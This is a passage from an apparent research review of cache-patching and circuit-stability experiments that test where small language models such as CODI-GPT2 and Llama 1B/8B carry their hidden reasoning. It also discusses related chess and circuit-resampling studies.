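| values, layers 0–7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| keys, layers 8–11 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Corrupting the late values after the sixth thought lowers the score for 13 to about the level of guessing, a drop well over the required 0.50. Corrupting the same amount of cache in the keys has no effect, so the drop is not just a result of disturbing these layers. This completes the case for CODI-GPT2. The transfer results show that the late values can supply the counterfactual answer, and the corruption results show that the same values are needed for the original one.

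The transfer results alone could have come from values that can override the answer but play no part in normal runs.

Timing matters again, since the same corruption applied after the fifth thought lowers the score by only about 0.23, which would fail the test. The model can presumably still use its intact hidden state to put the right information into the sixth thought.

Matched corruption can exaggerate the damage, and a comparison with zeroing suggests that it did here. When Ding and colleagues set all the values for the thoughts to zero, 13 still won in 42.5% of the problems, twice as often as after matched corruption of the late values. The realistic replacement did more harm, although they describe zeroing as the harsher treatment. Zeroing also lowered the score for 13 by more than half, so the values clearly matter under both treatments.

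Zeroing the keys for the thoughts left the score at 0.900, while zeroing the question's keys and values lowered it to 0.254. So the late values are necessary but not sufficient. The question's entries may still supply a number, as in the subtraction explanation, or the model may fail when so much of its cache is blank.

### A second model that looks the same at first

Sim-CoT-GPT2 has the same architecture and number of thoughts. If Ding and colleagues had only patched the late values and the hidden state after the sixth thought, the two models would have appeared to work in the same way. The other tests show where they differ:

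| Test after thought 6 | CODI-GPT2 | Sim-CoT-GPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 wins: values in layers 8–11, with hidden state | 0.996–1.000 | 1.000 |
| 19 wins: values in layers 0–7, with hidden state | 0.000–0.008 | 0.175–0.208 |
| 19 wins: last thought only, with hidden state | 0.203 | 0.516 |
| Model writes 19: values in layers 8–11, with hidden state | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Model writes 19: the same values, without hidden state | 0.978 | 0.636 |
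| 13 still wins: values in layers 8–11 corrupted | 0.211 | 0.606 |

The carrier is shorter in Sim-CoT-GPT2, where the last two thoughts are enough for a target win of 0.995. The late values also depend more on the hidden state. Without it, the model writes the counterfactual answer in only 64 percent of cases.

Corrupting the late values lowers the score for 13, as expected, but only to 0.606. Because the score stays above 0.50, Ding and colleagues don't claim that these values are necessary in this model. The hidden state might explain this weaker effect too. If it carries part of the calculation, the recipient's own hidden state could help preserve 13 while the cache contains the wrong values.

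Sim-CoT-GPT2 also differs from CODI-GPT2 in the effect of replacing the whole cache before the last thought. After the fifth thought, replacing all the keys and values for the thoughts, but not the hidden state, transfers 19 in 36 percent of cases. Also replacing the question's entries raises this to 98 percent, whereas in CODI-GPT2 it raises the rate only from 70 to 76 percent. Sim-CoT-GPT2 apparently uses much more information from the question when it produces its final thought. Testing only the entries for the thoughts at this stage could therefore make the cache seem like a minor factor in this model.

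### One small arithmetic problem

The problems about balls, books and coins all follow one formula, subtracting one number and adding another. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the three wordings test whether the result depends on vocabulary, not whether it holds for other tasks. They argue that SCIT needs such problems. Researchers must know the exact counterfactual answer and be able to build sources that share one number but not another, and ordinary collections of word problems seldom allow this.

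Two further tests on the same GPT-2 models kept the formula. One put a neutral sentence before the question. Copying the values in layers 8 and 9 of CODI-GPT2 still gave a target win of 0.917, compared with 0.000 for layers 0 to 7, so the location doesn't depend on the exact position of each word.

Larger numbers weakened the effect. With 100 to 500 blue balls, 100 to 500 red balls left and 10 to 99 given away, the late values scored 0.761 after the sixth thought and the early ones 0.081. The pattern is the same, but 0.761 would narrowly miss the 0.80 threshold for a carrier. The researchers treat this test as secondary because random sources also scored highly with these numbers.

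To extend the method to ordinary word problems, they propose writing each solution as a small program. Changing one number and rerunning the program would give the exact counterfactual answer. Rewording the problem or adding irrelevant details would test whether the carrier stays in the same place. They have not yet run this experiment.

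## Whether the location holds across tasks, model sizes and training runs

The late values in CODI-GPT2 are the best-tested location so far, but they were tested in one small model solving one kind of problem. Ding and colleagues also ran their test on Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that reason in six hidden thoughts, and on tasks other than arithmetic. They first trained most of these models further on the tasks, because the original versions failed several of the tasks.

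### From the thoughts to the prompt

The table shows the target win for patches that replace the keys and values of one segment after the sixth thought:

| Task | 1B model: thoughts | 1B model: prompt | 8B model: thoughts | 8B model: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic (balls, books, coins) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Three-step arithmetic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
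| Arithmetic with a condition | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Looking up an entry in a list | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Finding a person's room from their badge | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

In the 1B model, replacing all of an arithmetic question's cached entries once the thoughts are complete leaves the answer unchanged. In the 8B model, the question still matters but the thoughts don't. Matched corruption gave the same result. When Ding and colleagues replaced the 8B model's prompt entries with those from a random arithmetic problem, the original answer never ranked first. When they replaced the thoughts in the same way, it still ranked first 99 percent of the time.

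Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B model also relies on the prompt for the last two tasks. If the table covered only arithmetic, I would read the results as a simple effect of scale.

 

Ding and colleagues warn against inferring a general rule about model size from these results. A 4-billion-parameter model from another family could not do the tasks at all.

The 1B results also agree with CODI-GPT2 less closely than they appear to in the table. In CODI-GPT2, a source transferred the answer only if it matched the whole calculation. In the 1B model trained on these tasks, at least one source that matched only part of the calculation did as well as one that matched all of it. So the thoughts are the carrier in both models, but they may carry different things. The most effective group of four layers also varied. In a publicly released 1B model with 16 layers, it was layers 8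 to 11 for two-step problems and layers 12 to 15 for three-step ones.

Attention weights would have wrongly pointed to the prompt here. When the 1B model produces its answer to an arithmetic problem, the heads that matter most put 78 percent of their attention on the prompt and 11 percent on the thoughts, but only the thoughts transfer the answer.

### What the 8B model takes from the prompt

Replacing the whole prompt shows little about which information the 8B model uses, so Ding and colleagues replaced one part at a time:

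| Task | Part replaced | Target win |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | the starting number of red balls | 1.00 |
| Looking up an entry | the matching entry | 1.00 |
| Finding a room | the question | 1.00 |
| Finding a room | the list of people, or the list of rooms | 0.00 |
| Evaluating an expression | all the stated facts | 0.98 |
| Evaluating an expression | only the input values | 0.63 |
| Filtering and adding up a list | the filtering rule | 1.00 |
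| Filtering and adding up a list | only the threshold in the rule | 0.44 |

In the room task, the question names the person, so replacing the question's entries changes whom the model is asked about. In the arithmetic task, replacing the entries for one number is enough.

When the prompt's cached entries came from a random, unrelated problem, the 8B model gave that problem's answer in up to 100 percent of cases. This too is what we would expect if the model works from the facts in the cached prompt, since it has in effect received a different question. But late values from a random problem mostly led CODI-GPT2 to write a number that wasn't on the list of candidate answers. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the 8B result as copying visible facts and don't count it as evidence of hidden reasoning.

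They then tested whether the 8B model needs its thoughts. When they scored the candidate answers before the model had gone through its hidden steps, the right answer came first on all 32 arithmetic problems. When they let the model complete all six thoughts and then set their cached entries to zero, the right answer still came first on all 24 problems. When they set the prompt's entries to zero instead, the right answer came first on 42 percent of problems for arithmetic and 13 percent for the list task.

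These experiments rule out the idea that the 8B model builds up its answer in the cached thoughts, but they don't settle when it computes the answer. It may have the answer before the first thought, or it may go back to the prompt at the end. The damage from zeroing the prompt favours the second explanation, but zeroing is a harsh replacement, and a model that already had the answer might also fail if most of its cache were zeroed.

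The number of heads needed to transfer the answer also varies with the model and task. In CODI-GPT2, the most important head alone transferred the answer in about 2 percent of pairs. In the 8B model, replacing the prompt's entries for a single head transferred the arithmetic answer in 99.6 percent of pairs. When the task was to look up an entry, the top head alone had no effect, and it took eight heads to reach the same level.

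### Cells without a verdict

Some models failed the competence requirement, so Ding and colleagues draw no conclusion about them. Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model, picked the right answer 25 to 29 percent of the time, about as often as guessing among four candidates. Models also failed at following paths through a graph and at tracking a changing state over longer sequences. One 8B model fitted its training examples without learning the rule behind them. It applied the rule correctly to eight of the nine possible two-symbol sequences but failed on whichever one the researchers left out of training.

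They also give no verdict for some harder list problems, because random sources transferred their own answers too often. They seem to apply this standard inconsistently, since random sources did so just as reliably in the 8B arithmetic tasks, where they do give a verdict.

### Three more training runs

A location could also be an accident of one training run. Ding and colleagues trained three more GPT-2 models with the CODI method. All three did the task well, with the right answer first in 94 to 99 percent of cases, but none reproduced the original location:

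| Part replaced | Original | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values for the thoughts, layers 8–9 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| values for the thoughts, layers 10–11 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| keys and values for the thoughts | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| keys and values for the prompt | – | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| whole cache | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Neither the thoughts nor the prompt reached the required 0.80, so these models have no localized carrier under the test's rules. In run 1, the thoughts alone and the prompt alone would account for at most 57 percent of the pairs between them, even if they never succeeded on the same pair, but the whole cache accounts for 87 percent. At least 30 percent of the pairs therefore need both segments. That minimum is 23 percent in run 2 and 34 percent in run 3.

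In other training runs, the location changed entirely. GPT-2 models trained with a higher learning rate relied on the prompt instead of the thoughts. Two runs of the same recipe with 16 thoughts both produced competent models, but one relied on the thoughts and the other on the prompt. The two runs already differed in this way at the earliest point in training that the researchers examined.

Ding and colleagues also followed one short training run. Between steps 100 and 440 of the saved history, the target win for the whole cache rose from 0.58 to 0.81, and the prompt's score rose with it. The score for the thoughts stayed between about 0.14 and 0.23. So in this run, the calculation didn't start in the prompt and gradually move into the thoughts. They therefore limit their main claim to the original CODI-GPT2 model rather than the method that produced it.

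### When the number of thoughts varies

All these models use a fixed number of thoughts, which makes it easy to match positions between two runs. In a pilot study, Ding and colleagues used a rule that stopped the model after three, four or five thoughts. They matched thoughts by counting back from the last one, so the source run's final thought replaced the recipient run's.

The two runs stopped at different points in 27 of the 48 pairs. Replacing the keys and values for the thoughts together with the hidden state transferred the answer in 47 pairs, including 26 of those 27. For the thoughts, replacing the keys and values of the last two was enough. Replacing keys and values without the hidden state transferred the answer in only 27 pairs, and replacing the hidden state alone did so in 14. Replacing the prompt never transferred the answer.

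The cache and the hidden state therefore work together here, unlike in CODI-GPT2 after its sixth thought. Patching the values with the hidden state also succeeded in 47 pairs, and patching the keys with the hidden state succeeded in 18. The researchers don't credit the values alone because they consider 18 too high, although it is only slightly more than the 14 pairs in which patching just the hidden state succeeded. They didn't test necessity or let the model decide again when to stop after the patch.

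### A cheaper search

If the location has to be found again for every model and task, the number of configurations to test matters. The full search patches keys, values or both in each of three segments (thoughts, prompt and whole cache), which makes nine configurations. Ding and colleagues also tried a two-stage search, which first patches keys and values together in each segment, then patches them separately only in the selected segment. This takes five configurations. Over 12 combinations of model and task, the two-stage search needed 60 configurations instead of 108 and reached the same verdict as the full search in all 12.

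The saving is smaller in practice. Running the two stages as separate jobs changed the total time by less than 2 percent, because each job had to recompute the unpatched runs. Storing those runs cut the time by 35 to 40 percent in one test on an 8B model. The checks on competence, source semantics, written answers and matched corruption are still necessary.

The 12 combinations were also easy cases, with scores at or near 0 or 1. A staged search could go wrong when replacing keys and values together works less well than replacing values alone. In CODI-GPT2 after the fifth thought, replacing values alone scored 0.750 and replacing both scored 0.583.

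### Other interventions on hidden reasoning

The shift away from the thoughts in larger models fits a result from Li and colleagues, who zeroed one thought at a time and found that stronger base models changed their answers less often with both Coconut and CODI. But zeroing a single thought can't show whether the model relied on the prompt or on its other thoughts instead.

Li and colleagues also measured how the thoughts influence each other. They zeroed one thought, stopped the model at a later one, and measured how much its predictions for the right answer changed. When models wrote out their reasoning, at least 60 percent of the measured influence ran from one step to the next. Between hidden thoughts, much more of the influence skipped steps. In Coconut models, early thoughts often had their strongest effect on the last one, while the pattern in CODI models varied with the base model.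 The pattern of influence therefore depends on the training method, even with the same base model.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reports a model whose thoughts seem to carry almost nothing. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose chess moves after four hidden thoughts, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. Before and after this last stage, he filled the thought positions with different things and counted legal moves, here in percent:

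| In place of the thoughts | Before, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| one average thought from other boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| random vectors of similar length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The model did just as well with an average thought, which contains nothing about the current board. A researcher who had used only zeros would have missed this and concluded that the thoughts were essential. The thoughts were nearly identical from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

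Kshirsagar concludes that the benefit of reinforcement learning lies in the model's weights and not in a scratchpad that the model uses. The experiments are good evidence against the scratchpad, at least for this model. Locating the benefit in the weights is less of a discovery, since training can only improve a model by changing its weights. He also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because with zeros it kept 16 percent of its legal moves instead of 2 percent. But it lost a legal move on about as many boards after training (49) as before (47). All the results come from a single training run.

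The task may explain much of the difference from CODI-GPT2. The chess model chose a strong chess program's best move only 9 to 10 percent of the time, which Kshirsagar says is about the rate for random legal moves. It may not have been doing any multi-step calculation for its thoughts to carry. The arithmetic problems require an intermediate result, and a model as small as GPT-2 may need the extra steps to compute it. A larger model may be able to compute it while reading the question, as the 8B results suggest.

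The interventions also differ. Kshirsagar replaced the model's input vectors at the thought positions, which also changes everything computed from them. Ding and colleagues replaced cached entries after the model had computed them. This could be why zeros ruined the chess model but had no effect on the 8B model's thoughts.

Similar results can also lead to opposite conclusions. Kshirsagar compares his findings with those for Switch, a model with 8 billion parameters that reasons partly in hidden states. On mathematics problems that Switch had solved using hidden steps, zeroing those steps cut its accuracy from 100 to 33 percent, skipping them lowered it by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by 9.5. The Switch researchers took this as evidence that the hidden steps help solve the problems. Random vectors barely affected the chess model's performance,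 so the two models may simply differ. Neither study inserted hidden steps from a problem with a known different answer, which would have directly tested what information they carry.

### Circuits from resampled data

Circuits raise the same question of stability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it changes with the sample. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in either:

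$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

One study drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both, was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges share about 72. Newly generated datasets gave an overlap of 0.790 and reworded prompts 0.799, although the last figure leaves out one of the three tasks. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

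Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. A search that ranks edges by average score can then easily change which edges near the cutoff it keeps.

The location also depends on the settings of the search. In one Llama model, two circuits for completing a year had 10 and 28 edges but shared only three. Each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 percent of the prompts. Two circuits for indirect objects, with six and nine edges, shared only one, but their small overlap is unsurprising because they disagreed with the full model on 69 percent of the prompts.

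Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They recommend reporting the average overlap with every circuit.

### Circuits for reworded tasks

A circuit may still work on new prompts even when overlap is low. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by finding a circuit on one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another version that differs in wording, complexity or subject matter. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

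Faithfulness fell most on a task in which the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model must name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only on questions about the first object would not have revealed this drop.

Edge overlap did not predict well which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Under the proposed threshold of 0.8, even a typical pair that worked in both directions would count as unstable. A study of stability needs to measure both overlap, which shows whether a search returns the same edges, and faithfulness on new prompts, which shows whether those edges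 still reproduce the model's behavior.

Mixing the versions in one dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the search can return a circuit that combines separate mechanisms and still scores well. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but 98 percent of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping the prompts by their edge scores and then searching for a circuit in each group.

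Averages in a cache grid can also hide such groups, but only when the averages are well away from 0 and 1. A target win of 1.000 means that the patch worked on every pair. The 0.37 for the thoughts in the first retrained GPT-2 model could come from a patch that works on some kinds of problem and never on others. Sorting the pairs by their numbers would be an easy way to check.
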